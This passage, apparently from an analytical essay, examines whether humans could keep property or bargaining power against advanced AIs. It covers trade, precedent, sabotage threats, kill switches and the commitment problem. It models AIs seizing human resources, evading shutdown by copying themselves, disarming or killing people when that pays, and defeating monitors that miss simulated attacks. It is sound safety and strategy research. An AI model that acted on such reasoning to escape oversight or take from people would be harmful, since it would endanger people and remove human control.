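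Peace is still not guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack too. The more trade is worth to the AIs, the less confident they need to be that humans will keep trading. If the whole series of trades is worth 6,000 to them, they do better to trade only if they think humans are more likely than not to keep trading. If it is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein argue that the law could provide some of this confidence, since by granting AIs these rights, humans would show that they meant to trade.

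The numbers are only illustrative, but two simplifications in the model affect the conclusion. The first is that it gives distant gains the same weight as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would generally only raise the number of trades required, but that holds only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. If AIs discounted the future by 5% a year, trade with humans would deter them from attacking only if it brought them more each year than 5% of what they could gain by an attack. For an attack worth 1,000, trade would have to be worth more than 50 a year.

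The second simplification is that an attacker's total is 5,000 no matter when it attacks, as if it lost everything it had earned by trading. An AI that kept those earnings, and could count on humans to stay peaceful, might do best to trade for as long as trade benefited it and attack afterwards. Humans who foresaw this would have a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation emerges only if the series has no fixed end, and a predictable date for human obsolescence would be a fixed end.

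They also cite evidence that trade discourages violence among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This supports the general mechanism, but both sides in these cases still had something to offer, so it isn't evidence of how a much stronger party behaves once the trade has lost its value.

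### What if humans have nothing left to sell?

Salib and Goldstein say that their argument fails if humans have nothing to offer. The AIs would then do best to seize human resources. People could sell land or minerals for a while, but the AIs would need to buy them only once. Leasing them instead would bring continuing payments, but a lease is a legal claim, and the AIs would need some other reason to honour it.

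After the sales, trade would have to depend on human labour. Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage, provided that AIs are short of something people do not need. For example, an AI short of specialised chips might hire people to maintain its servers and pay them with electricity. But if it were short of energy, it would do better to cut people off and use the power itself.

They suggest that greater power could move AIs towards the first case. For example, a very capable AI might build fusion reactors, and chips would then be the scarce resource instead of energy. But an AI short of chips would have reason to build more chip factories, which require land, power and materials that people use too. Hiring people would make sense in the meantime, but would continue to make sense only if something other than those shared resources limited how many chips the AIs could make.

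The law could try to prolong human usefulness. Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding AIs to improve their own capabilities without human oversight, or to get better at tasks that humans still do best. Because a violation might do no immediate harm, they would base the penalty on how much it could help an AI become ungovernable. Such penalties could deter an AI that still gained from contracts and property under human law, because it would have something to lose. The deterrent would weaken as those gains shrank, which is when people would most need the protection.

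Even without trade, the AIs might avoid a war because of what it would destroy. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could therefore expect 40% from fighting and would prefer any peaceful division that gave it more. If the AIs' chance of winning rose to 90%, they could expect 72% from a war and humans 8%. Peace would still be better for both, but humans might keep little more than 8%. If the AIs could win with certainty and lose nothing, the threat of war would protect no human property.

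### Assadi's argument from precedent

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, drops the assumption that AIs want to employ humans. Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, thinks AIs with property of their own would leave human owners alone even if those owners lived entirely on rents and dividends. His argument has three steps:

1. AIs that own things and trade with each other benefit from secure property.
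2. If they took everything from humans, each AI would have to wonder whether it might be next.
3. That fear would discourage work and investment, so the AIs would lose more than they gained.

His main example is Alaska, where the total wealth outside federal property is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. He thinks they don't do this mainly because nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards, though he grants that other Americans' affection for Alaskans plays some part.

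Whether this fear would deter the AIs depends on how much humans own and how large the added risk is. Suppose humans own 1% of all wealth. If the AIs took this share and divided it in proportion to what each already owns, each would become about 1% richer. An AI that wanted to maximise its expected wealth would object if it thought the precedent added more than a 1% chance of losing everything itself. If humans owned half of all wealth, each AI would double its wealth, and the added risk would have to exceed 50% to deter it.

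AIs' fear of being expropriated next therefore protects small human holdings better than large ones. Humans would be most exposed while they still owned most of the world, although AIs would also be more likely to need human labour then. Damage to the wider economy would make expropriation less attractive whether humans owned a lot or a little.

Assadi takes his evidence of such damage from Soviet Russia. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, he says that after the Bolsheviks confiscated land and factories, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. A civil war was going on at the same time, so confiscation cannot account for all of this. A more basic weakness of the comparison is that the Bolsheviks took property from people who were running the farms and factories, whereas in Assadi's scenario humans no longer produce anything.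 Taking their property would not interrupt production, so any damage would have to come from how the AIs reacted.

Assadi also thinks that a right to wages would give companies a stronger reason to align their AIs, because an AI would repay its developer only if it wanted to. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objects that developers who could train an AI to hand over its wages could train it to do whatever else they wanted, which would make property rights less important. Assadi replies that the goals of later AIs may drift from those of the first ones, and that property rights would protect people if that happened.

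### Could AIs make an exception only for humans?

Filan's main objection in the AXRP episode is that AIs could keep property rights for those who produce something and take everything from those who don't. An AI that was still useful would have no reason to think it would lose its property next.

Assadi answers that today's useful AIs will also become obsolete. If newer models replaced them, they would be in the same position as humans, living on what they had saved. A rule that the useless lose their property is therefore bad for anyone who expects to become useless. Assadi says upgrades might keep older AIs useful, but asks why humans could not be upgraded too. Filan expects AIs to be easier to improve than humans, because their developers can design them for it and inspect them in detail.

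They also consider a case in which the strongest AIs never become obsolete. These AIs do 60% of the work, weaker AIs do 40%, and humans do none. The strongest AIs would have nothing to fear, but the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages if they saw humans lose everything. Filan points out that the strongest AIs could get rid of the weaker ones and run more copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi replies that small, cheap models may always be the best choice for simple, repetitive work, so the strongest AIs would have to replace the ones they had destroyed.

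These answers work against a rule that takes property from the useless. They work less well against a rule that takes it only from humans, because an obsolete AI is still an AI. Older AIs could agree to protect one another once they become obsolete and leave humans out, like the AIs in the earlier example that insured each other against becoming useless. To object to such a rule, an AI would have to fear that the others would later extend it to obsolete AIs, which is a weaker reason than knowing that the existing rule would one day apply to itself.

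Assadi doubts that AIs would naturally divide the world into AIs and humans, since most possible divisions do not lead to war and many coalitions could include both. He thinks denying AIs rights would make that division more likely, and he points to slave revolts that ended in massacres of free people. He is probably right that AIs with no legal standing would have more reason to see humans as a single opponent. But even if AIs had rights, the line between the two groups would still be easy to describe and, in most cases, to apply.

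Property can stay secure for one group while another loses it. Under President Andrew Jackson, the United States took the lands of the Cherokees and other peoples with whom it had made treaties. Assadi argues that this was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because it gave other tribes good reason to distrust American promises and made the wars against them more costly. But the distrust he describes was among people who resembled the victims, while white Americans went on buying and developing land. If expropriating humans frightened mainly other humans, that fear would do little to deter AIs from doing it.

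Assadi's own proposal would also abolish one kind of property, because companies could no longer own AIs. He compares this with the abolition of slavery, after which people continued to own everything else. Abolition changed what people could own without excluding a class of owners, but it is another sign that a society can sharply change one part of its property rules without destroying the rest.

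How hard it would be to agree on an exception would depend partly on how closely human and AI property were connected. If humans and AIs owned shares in the same companies and lent each other money, taking human assets would disrupt the AIs' finances too. If humans mostly held separate land and bank accounts, the AIs could take these with much less disruption. An exception would also be harder to define if some human minds ran on computers or some people had extensive machine upgrades, because it would be less clear who counted as human.

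### How well could AIs coordinate?

Assadi also considers a rule that would reserve property for parties with superhuman skill at coordination. He argues that rationality alone would not make coordination easy, because rational parties can still fail to agree when they hide information from each other or cannot bind themselves to keep their promises. Reading each other's code would be of limited help, since neural networks are hard to interpret, even for the AIs that run on them.

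AIs could jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces their agreement. But one party might hide a flaw in it, and a less sophisticated party might be unable to find it. The same problem would affect the joint successor that Dai imagines, so it is an obstacle to merging.

In the AXRP episode, Assadi goes further and doubts that merging would have any obvious use. He mentions averaging the parameters of two neural networks, which he says nobody does for any practical purpose. But the kind of merger Dai expects is meant to save the resources spent on enforcing contracts, and it does not require averaging parameters.

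Assadi's other reply is that large differences in skill do not usually lead to theft within a shared legal system. Amazon coordinates far more people and capital than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet it does not seize his stock. The example shows that the weak can be safe under shared laws, but the man is also a citizen with a vote, and the government that protects him is stronger than Amazon. Humans would have no comparable protector against AIs that controlled the government.

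Those AIs could change the law, so they might not need to break it. Salib and Goldstein discuss the reverse danger, that human governments might tax AIs until the AIs' property rights meant almost nothing. They note that governments rarely do this to foreigners and foreign companies, even though neither can vote, because it would destroy the gains from dealing with them. Humans without political power over AIs could rely on the same restraint only while AIs still profited from dealing with them.

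### Many AIs or few, gradual change or sudden

The three arguments break down in different circumstances:

| Circumstance | Hanson's shared law | Salib and Goldstein's trade | Assadi's precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AIs merge or act as one | Fails | Can still work | Fails |
| Humans have nothing to sell | Can still work | Fails | Can still work |
| AIs can easily agree to exclude only humans | Fails | Can still work | Fails |
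| One AI suddenly overpowers everyone | Fails | Fails | Fails |

If AIs had merged completely and humans had nothing left to sell them, none of the arguments would protect human property. A long period with many separate AIs would be safer, especially if some of them expected to become obsolete and all of them depended on the same courts and markets.

Assadi expects change to be gradual. His personal estimate is only a 5 to 10% chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve their own software faster and faster. He reasons that developers would be limited to the chips they already had and data the AIs produced themselves, though he describes the data on returns to research as extremely noisy. He also notes that the best AIs in early 2026 outperformed nearly all professional programmers on competition problems but struggled to book flights. With such uneven abilities, AIs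 would have to work alongside humans for a time, but the gaps could close quickly.

Some historical cases support Assadi's view that gradual contact matters. The British let some Indian royal houses keep their lands, and even the Mongols did not take everything from the peoples they conquered. In Tasmania, where the technological gap was enormous and the two sides had no shared legal system, settlers killed or removed the native population. Assadi concludes that a powerful AI society that formed separately and met human society suddenly would be much more likely to expropriate people than AIs that had developed within the human economy. But even his milder cases were conquests, so an AI that behaved similarly might leave people with some of their property but little say over the rest.

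Having many AIs can also raise the chance that at least one expropriates humans. In the AXRP episode, Filan imagines that each AI has a 0.5% chance of doing so, and that the first breach makes others more likely. With 200 independent AIs, the chance of at least one breach is about 63%. Assadi admits that this is somewhat concerning but suggests that AIs would police each other to protect the system. That would work if they could stop the first offender before others followed.

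While the AIs were separate, each would have a reason to oppose taking human property, because it might be next. If they expected to merge soon, that protection could weaken in advance, since they could leave human property alone until the merger and take it afterwards without frightening one another. Human legal claims would then survive only if the merger agreement included them, and the AIs would include them only if they needed human cooperation before the merger or if one of them cared about the owners.

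Animals and people not yet born own nothing, so a rule that protects owners would not protect them. Filan observes that humans do not extend their rule against killing to animals, although animals do not want to die. Assadi replies that animals do not follow such a rule, and that AIs, unlike most people, will expect more capable successors and think about the example they set. This gives AIs a reason to spare parties that can keep the same rules they do. Animals could benefit from it only if some owner held property for their sake, which would give them indirect weight.

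## Could the threat of sabotage give people bargaining power?

Property that no court protects can still be safe if its owners could do enough damage to anyone who took it. People with nothing useful left to offer advanced AIs might still be able to wreck things the AIs value, and might agree not to in return for a share.

### The power to hurt

*The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), distinguishes brute force from coercion. A party using brute force takes what it wants, which works only if it is stronger than its opponent. A party using coercion threatens harm so that its opponent will choose to give way. Schelling writes that "the power to hurt is bargaining power".

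This matters to weak parties because they can sometimes hurt an opponent they could never defeat. In Schelling's Cold War example, everyone believed the Soviet Union could destroy people and buildings in New York or Hawaii, even though nobody believed it could conquer either place.

Coercion could work on an AI that felt no pain, but only if the AI had something to lose. An AI that cared about its goals but not its own survival might not mind losing one copy of itself if other copies kept running. To coerce it, people would have to threaten something its goals depended on, such as most of its computing power.

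The AIs must also be able to avoid the harm by complying. Schelling points out that the prospect of certain death gives a victim no choice. If people were going to sabotage the AIs whatever the AIs did, the AIs would have no reason to offer them anything.

### What would a human threat need?

A threat of sabotage could win concessions from AIs only under five conditions:

- People have the means to damage something the AIs value.
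- Those means survive until people decide to use them, even if the AIs try to remove them first.
- People have a reason to carry out the threat if the AIs refuse.
- The AIs know about the threat and what would trigger it.
- The AIs believe that people will not carry it out if they comply.

It is unclear whether people have the means to sabotage a powerful AI even now. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that no single switch could turn off a powerful AI, because such systems run on many computers. Researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

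Axios also describes a 2024 proposal by a think tank, the Center for a New American Security, for chips that run only with a valid licence. Such chips would suit Schelling's kind of bargaining, because people could restore the licence as soon as the AIs complied. However, countries would have to agree to put the mechanism in every cutting-edge chip, and engineers would have to make it more resistant to tampering. AIs that made their own chips could leave it out.

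The second and fourth conditions are hard to meet together, since anything people reveal about their means of sabotage could help the AIs remove those means. Countries with nuclear weapons deal with this by announcing that they have missile submarines but hiding where the submarines are. People would find it much harder to hide anything from AIs that ran their communications.

People would also need to notice when the AIs broke the agreement. Of 40 simulated attacks, Anthropic's monitoring system missed 20 in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten, according to Axios. If people noticed only half of all violations, the threat of punishment would lose about half its force.

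People would also need to know which AI was responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants planned a US response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and identifying the attacker emerged as a key need. If several AIs had made a deal with people, one of them could break it and let another take the blame.

As for the third condition, people who depended on the same networks as the AIs would often do better to back down than to carry out their threat. They would have less to lose if the AIs were about to kill them anyway, so a threat to retaliate against extermination is easier to believe than one to retaliate against a missed payment. AIs might also expect people to retaliate out of anger, since responders in ultimatum games often reject low offers even though doing so leaves them with nothing.

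### What would sabotage cost people?

Published studies of large-scale countermeasures examine how people could stop a rogue AI, meaning one outside human control. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, assesses three options and finds that none is likely to be reliable. One is a global internet shutdown, which would severely disrupt essential services and probably still not be fully effective. Part of the difficulty, according to a Vox article on this research, is that a rogue AI could copy itself to other servers before people shut it down.

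Vermeer concludes that people should plan before a crisis and, above all, prevent one. His paper leaves out attempts to deter or coerce an AI, so it is evidence about the means of sabotage, not about what people could gain by threatening it. A countermeasure too weak to stop an AI might still do enough damage that the AI would make concessions to avoid it.

But people gain less from a threat if carrying it out would also harm them. Under the earlier formula for threats with transferable payoffs, the party making the threat gains half the difference between the victim's loss and its own. Suppose people own 2% of all resources and a shutdown would destroy half of that, or 1% of everything. If the AIs would also lose 1% of everything, people would gain nothing from the threat.

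### How much could a threat be worth?

Suppose people can sabotage the AIs without hurting themselves, and the sabotage has a 5% chance of destroying 20% of what the AIs value. The AIs' expected loss is 1% of what they value, so they would concede at most that much to avoid it, unless they especially disliked risk.

They would concede the full 1% only if they were sure that people would attack if refused and would not attack if paid. More generally, the limit is:

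expected damage × (chance of an attack if the AIs refuse − chance of an attack if they comply)

If the AIs put these chances at 80% and 30%, they would concede at most 0.5%.

The AIs could also disarm people. If doing so were certain to work and used up 0.1% of their resources, they would concede no more than 0.1%, however much damage sabotage could do. The same kind of ceiling applies to chips or labour.

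But an attempt to disarm people might fail. Suppose people would respond by using whatever means of sabotage they had left. The AIs' expected loss from trying is then 0.1% plus 1% times the chance that those means survive.

| Chance that the means of sabotage survive | Expected cost to the AIs of trying to disarm people | The most the AIs would concede |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
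| 50% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 1% | 1% |
| 100% | 1.1% | 1% |

In this example, people could demand the full value of their threat only if the threat had at least a 90% chance of surviving an attack.

It is also generous to assume that sabotage would damage 20% of what the AIs value. Destroying a fifth of their machines might only delay them while they built more. Patient AIs would lose almost nothing from a year's delay, while AIs that discounted the future by 5% a year would lose about 5% of what they value. Patient AIs would therefore be harder to threaten, although they would also lose less by sparing people.

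### When is a weak threat worse than none?

Even a ceiling of 0.1% is a million times the billionth of their resources that AIs might give up by keeping people alive. If people asked only to be left alone, and the AIs trusted them to keep the peace, the AIs would do better to agree than to disarm them.

That trust could be hard to earn. Humanity does not act as one party, and a government or a small group might carry out the sabotage by mistake or because it rejected the agreement. If the AIs put the chance of this at 10%, they would expect to lose 10% of 1%, or 0.1%, by leaving people armed. They would lose the same amount by disarming people, so at any higher risk they would do better to disarm them. If they would lose only 0.01% by disarming people, they would do so at any risk above 1%. As AIs grew stronger and had less to lose by disarming people, people would have to become more trustworthy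 to avoid being disarmed.

The ability to sabotage a merged AI could get people killed, because the AI might disarm them that way. The merged AI described earlier, whose slight concern for people gives human welfare an indirect weight of 0.001, would spare harmless people because doing so would take only a billionth of its resources. Now suppose that people can sabotage it and that it sees a 30% risk that they will do so whatever it does. Sparing them while they are armed would lose it 0.3% of its resources, and killing them would use 0.1%. Killing them would therefore save it 0.2%, which is more than the 0.1% it would give up for human welfare, so it would kill them.

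The result would be different if the AI could disarm people without killing them for 0.15%. It would prefer that to killing them, which would take 0.1% and lose the 0.1% it places on their welfare, for a total of 0.2%. If an AI was going to take people's land and leave them to die anyway, a weak threat could hardly make things worse for them. Making a threat is most dangerous for people when the AI would otherwise have left them alone.

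Recipients in Handgraaf and colleagues' experiment also did worse with a little power than with none, but AIs could treat a weak threat as a reason to attack even without human psychology.

Totschnig (2025), in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, argues that prominent writers on AI risk have neglected this danger by concentrating on AIs that cause disaster by pursuing an assigned goal in an unforeseen way, rather than AIs that see people as a threat and try to eliminate them. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models the problem as a game in which people either trust an AI or try to shut it down, and the AI either cooperates or fights. The AI has a stronger incentive to fight if it expects an imminent attack. Once that incentive is strong enough, both sides attack in the only equilibrium, as in Salib and Goldstein's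 payoff table.

### Why might the two sides fight instead of making a deal?

War destroys what both sides could have shared, so there is usually some agreement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses a standard model from political science to ask why AIs and humans might fail to reach one. He considers AIs that have about as much power as humans. He sets aside much stronger AIs because they would lose almost nothing by fighting, and compares them to people stepping on ant-hills.

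In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, the figure also used in the table. Each side will refuse any share smaller than it expects to get by fighting. If the two sides agree about who would probably win, their minimum demands add up to less than the whole, so they can make a deal. But if each is too confident of winning, no deal can satisfy both.

| People's estimate of their own chance | The AIs' estimate of their own chance | The least people would accept | The least the AIs would accept | Is a deal possible? |
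|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 8% | 72% | Yes |
| 30% | 90% | 24% | 72% | Yes |
| 50% | 90% | 40% | 72% | No |

If a war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning can add up to as much as 125% before a deal becomes impossible. If it would destroy only 2%, the limit is about 102%. The less destructive the war would be, the more closely the two sides have to agree about who would win it for a deal to be possible.

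Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually likely between people and AIs. Nobody can convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war, and the two sides have no earlier wars to learn from. They may also analyse the same evidence differently. Many people might assume that AIs will always be docile, and so put the human side's chance of victory at 100%. Both sides would have a reason to bluff, and bluffs are harder to detect when nobody knows how strong either side is.

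A threat of sabotage could fail in the same way. Suppose people think they have a 25% chance of destroying 20% of what the AIs value, while the AIs think the chance is only 5%. People would then expect an attack to destroy 5% of that value on average, so they might think a demand for 2% was modest. The AIs would expect to lose only 1% and would concede no more than that, so they would refuse, and people would have to attack or back down.

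People could try to prove that they are capable of sabotage, but the proof might show the AIs how to prevent it. Participants in online discussions of AI mergers have suggested that the AIs could promise in advance to give people a larger share if an inspection confirms their claim. The inspector would have to be neutral, and people would need to be sure that it would not pass on what it learned. That would be hard if the AIs were much better than people at building and examining inspectors.

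Even with perfect information, the two sides might fight because their relative strength was changing. Suppose they divide 1 unit a year for ten years. People have a 30% chance of winning a war this year but only a 5% chance in any later year, and a war would permanently destroy 20% of the yearly amount. If people fight now, they can expect 30% of 8 units, or 2.4. If they don't fight, the AIs can give them at most the whole unit this year. In each of the next nine years, the AIs could prevent a war by giving them 5% of 0.8 units, or 0.04, so people would get at most 1.36 over the ten years. People would do better to fight now, unless the AIs could commit to giving them more later. AIs that expected this would have a reason to attack first.

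For the same reason, Goldstein expects an off-switch to be unusually hard to negotiate. An AI that accepted one would be weaker in every later negotiation.

A small act of sabotage could also start a much larger conflict. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit their attacks and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits its attacks, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by limiting its attacks only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same.

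Schelling argued that enemies keep wars limited by recognising obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Goldstein doubts that people and AIs would share enough of these boundaries. AIs may have no civilians for people to spare in exchange for the safety of human civilians, and an attack on a data centre inside a city would hurt the people who lived there. He mentions that the two sides could create a boundary deliberately, based on an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, by publishing a list that matched each human city with a particular group of computers, so that each side would know what it would lose by attacking. People would still need a way to destroy those computers, and the AIs would have to be unable to remove it.

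### Sabotage between governments

The best-known proposal for deterrence by sabotage is about threats between governments. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that tried to dominate others through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate.

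The Center for AI Safety's summary of the proposal, AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, explains why rivals would threaten sabotage. A state that built a superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it kept control of the system, and could endanger everyone if it lost control. Its rivals would therefore have a reason to intervene before that state succeeded, and the threat alone might be enough to stop it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to the debate that followed, argues that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn those threats into stable deterrence.

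The nuclear comparison has an important weakness. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how valuable victory must be to justify a nuclear first strike. Let π be the chance that the strike destroys the other side's weapons before it can retaliate, and let D be the damage from retaliation. Leaving aside other costs, victory must be worth at least:

D × (1 − π) ÷ π

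If D is 100, victory has to be worth 100 when π is 50% and 900 when π is 10%. Weapons that can survive a first strike therefore make peace more stable. The paper argues that the loser of a race to build AI has no second strike, because a state that controlled an advanced AI would dominate its rivals completely.

This objection is strong once a project has succeeded, but Hendrycks and colleagues rely on sabotage before that point. Their proposal depends more on whether rivals could tell how close a project was to success and sabotage it in time. If they couldn't tell, they might attack too early or wait too long.

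A leading state could also try to remove its rivals' reason to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to trample its adversaries if AI gave it a decisive advantage. Such a promise would be hard to make credible if the adversaries were very confident that the United States would gain this advantage and use it against them, but easier if they were uncertain. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the United States more resilient instead of trying to win the race or restrict progress.

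Governments are better placed to threaten each other with sabotage than humanity would be to threaten advanced AIs. Each government knows roughly what the other values and can attack data centres that people still operate. *Lessons from the Cold War*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the nuclear analogy to humanity and AI. But AIs might be able to remove people's means of retaliation, and people might be unable to find every copy of an AI.

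Threats between governments could still affect what advanced AIs end up valuing, because a government could demand a say in a rival's AI project while people still controlled it. Countries that couldn't carry out sabotage would depend on a more powerful government to make that demand for them, as would animals and people not yet born.

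## Can leverage held now be turned into lasting weight?

Chip factories, legal titles and the means of sabotage could all stop giving people leverage as AIs grow stronger. People might therefore want to trade them early for a promise of good treatment later. But the AIs would have to keep that promise when they would lose nothing by breaking it.

### The commitment problem

A party that expects to become stronger has reason to make generous promises now and break them later. The other party can foresee this, so it cannot rely on those promises, even if both would gain from a lasting deal. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it is why people in the earlier ten-year example would do better to fight at once.

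In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon described wars to stop a rival from rising, attacks to gain the advantage of striking first, and disputes over sources of power, such as high ground. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that a large and rapid shift in power can cause all three.

In Powell's analysis, two parties divide 1 unit in every period, and either can use force to secure an expected share, which destroys part of the total. To prevent an attack, the rising party can hand over the whole of the current unit and promise part of what comes later. The most it can credibly offer is:

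1 + δ × (B − M)

Here B is the value of everything from the next period on, M is what the rising party could then secure by force, and δ is the discount factor. Once strong, the rising party would never settle for less than M, so its promise to accept less is not credible. If the whole offer is worth less to the declining party than what it could secure by force today, it attacks.

Suppose a war would destroy 20% of everything and both sides are very patient. In one version of the model, the declining side attacks if its chance of victory is about to fall by more than 25 percentage points. In that version the declining side makes the offers, so it keeps everything saved by avoiding war. If the rising side made the offers, a smaller fall would be enough to make the declining side attack.

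Gradual change may avoid war without helping the weaker side keep what it has. In another of Fearon's models, two sides bargain over territory, and each concession strengthens the side that receives it. If small concessions shift power only slightly, the side making them gives in every time, because conceding leaves it no worse off than fighting would. People could lose their leverage over AIs in the same way. Goldstein gives the example of an AI's right to improve itself. Any compromise that allowed a little improvement would also shift a little power to the AI, and people might keep making such compromises without ever reaching one worth fighting over.

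### People who can withhold 0.3 today and nothing tomorrow

The same problem arises when people's only leverage is refusing to cooperate. Suppose some AIs have 1 unit of resources today and another tomorrow. People can deprive the AIs of 0.3 today by withholding consent, but tomorrow the AIs will need nothing from people. As in the earlier example, human utility in each period is the square root of what people get, and the AIs' utility is what they keep.

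Without a binding agreement, the AIs will give people nothing tomorrow, whatever they say today. The two sides therefore bargain only over today, and the Nash solution gives people 0.1. If the AIs can bind themselves, people get 0.05 each day instead.

| | People get today | People get tomorrow | Human utility over both days | Human weight today, tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No binding agreement | 0.1 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.63, 0 |
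| Binding agreement | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45, 0.45 |

The AIs give up 0.1 in total with or without the contract. Even a perfect contract could not get people more than 0.3, because the AIs would lose only 0.3 if people refused. But the contract lets people receive something after they can no longer demand it. If people needed 0.02 a day to survive, they would live through tomorrow only with the contract, unless they could save some of today's 0.1 and keep the AIs from taking it.

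### Why did elites give poor people the vote?

Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that voting rights solved a commitment problem in nineteenth-century Europe. Poor people could sometimes threaten a revolution, but the threat faded when conditions changed. After that, an elite that had promised them money would have had no reason to keep paying. Extending the vote let poor people set future taxes themselves, so they did not have to trust the elite's promise.

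Suppose a poor person earns 10 a year and taxes on the rich can add at most 5. A revolution would destroy part of the economy but leave each poor person with 12 a year permanently. If poor people could vote, they would choose the highest tax and get 15 every year. An elite that kept power would pay only in years when revolution was possible.

With a discount rate of 5% a year, the result depends on how often the threat returns:

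- If revolution is possible in one year out of ten, the payments are worth as much to poor people as a steady income of about 10.7. They would do better to revolt, so the elite has to give them the vote.
- If revolution is possible every other year, the payments are worth about 12.6 a year. Poor people accept them, and the elite keeps power.

A group that can only rarely threaten those in power can therefore win the vote, while a group that can do so often gets only money. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state before it became a democracy. Because human leverage over AIs might disappear and never return, temporary payments would be worth even less to people than they were to the poor in this example, and people would need lasting control over what the AIs did.

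### How well does the history fit?

Politicians sometimes gave this reason themselves. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's electoral reform in 1831, said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots preceded that reform and the next one in 1867. Swedish conservatives accepted electoral reform in 1918, after revolution in Russia and during mass protests at home. British taxes also rose, as Acemoglu and Robinson's theory predicts, from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927, although that period included the First World War.

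Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands followed the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany. A study of 244 English constituencies found that the rural riots of 1830 and 1831 led nearby voters to support politicians who favoured reform. This suggests that the violence changed votes, which is stronger evidence than the fact that reforms came after revolutions.

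Acemoglu and Robinson also argue that Enlightenment ideas about equality don't explain the timing of the reforms well, because those ideas had spread widely before many of the reforms took place. They doubt that parties extended the vote for their own advantage, since the Conservatives passed the 1867 reform and lost the next election. But they accept that women in Britain won the vote mostly because social values changed. In bargaining terms, that is closer to indirect weight than to leverage.

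Other researchers doubt that rulers usually share power on purpose. A study of every democratisation since 1800 suggests that deliberate choices of any kind explain at most about a third of them. In most of the others, rulers trying to keep power made mistakes that weakened their hold on it. Asterisk's *Democracy by Mistake* accepts that fear of unrest fits the end of apartheid in South Africa in 1994. It also cites Italy, which widened the vote in 1912 when it needed conscripts for a war in Libya.

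Elites may also share rights because they expect to profit. *Why do elites extend property rights* (2024) proposes that they do so to encourage investment rather than to prevent revolution. Like Italy's need for soldiers, this motive depends on people having something to contribute, so it would give AIs no reason to protect people they did not need.

The comparison with AIs has a more serious problem. Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that nobody can take the vote away again, but this happened in France, one of their own historical cases. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of February 1848 and removed 2.8 million men from the electorate in 1850, and a coup ended the republic in 1851. In Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), *A Theory of Political Transitions*, elites can overthrow a democracy, and they have more reason to do so because democracy redistributes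 more of their wealth.

Voting rights are hard to remove partly because voters form parties and can resist. These rights turn a temporary threat into a more permanent one. People who had lost all leverage over AIs could still have the vote, but they could do nothing if the AIs stopped counting their votes.

A declining party can also write rules to protect itself before it leaves power. *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* describes how outgoing authoritarian regimes have designed constitutions that shield their members from prosecution and give them an unfair advantage in later elections. This is closer to the position of people negotiating with AIs that will soon be stronger than they are. But an old elite that keeps its money and allies has more than the constitution to protect it.

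### Do institutions serve people only while they need them?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence even if no AI ever seized power. In its account, economies and governments have served people fairly well largely because these institutions could not function without them. People influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also by supplying the labour the institutions depend on.

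Wages have made up about 60% of US economic output for more than a century. If AIs did the work, most of that income would stop going to workers, who would have less to spend and less influence over what companies produced. Governments would collect more of their taxes from AI profits and have less reason to educate people or keep them productive. Today, a government also has to avoid antagonising its soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. It would have less to fear from the public if AIs did those jobs.

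Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, whose governments live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar comparison in their 2025 essay series, *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that powerful people who can rely on AI for labour will lose their reason to invest in everyone else.

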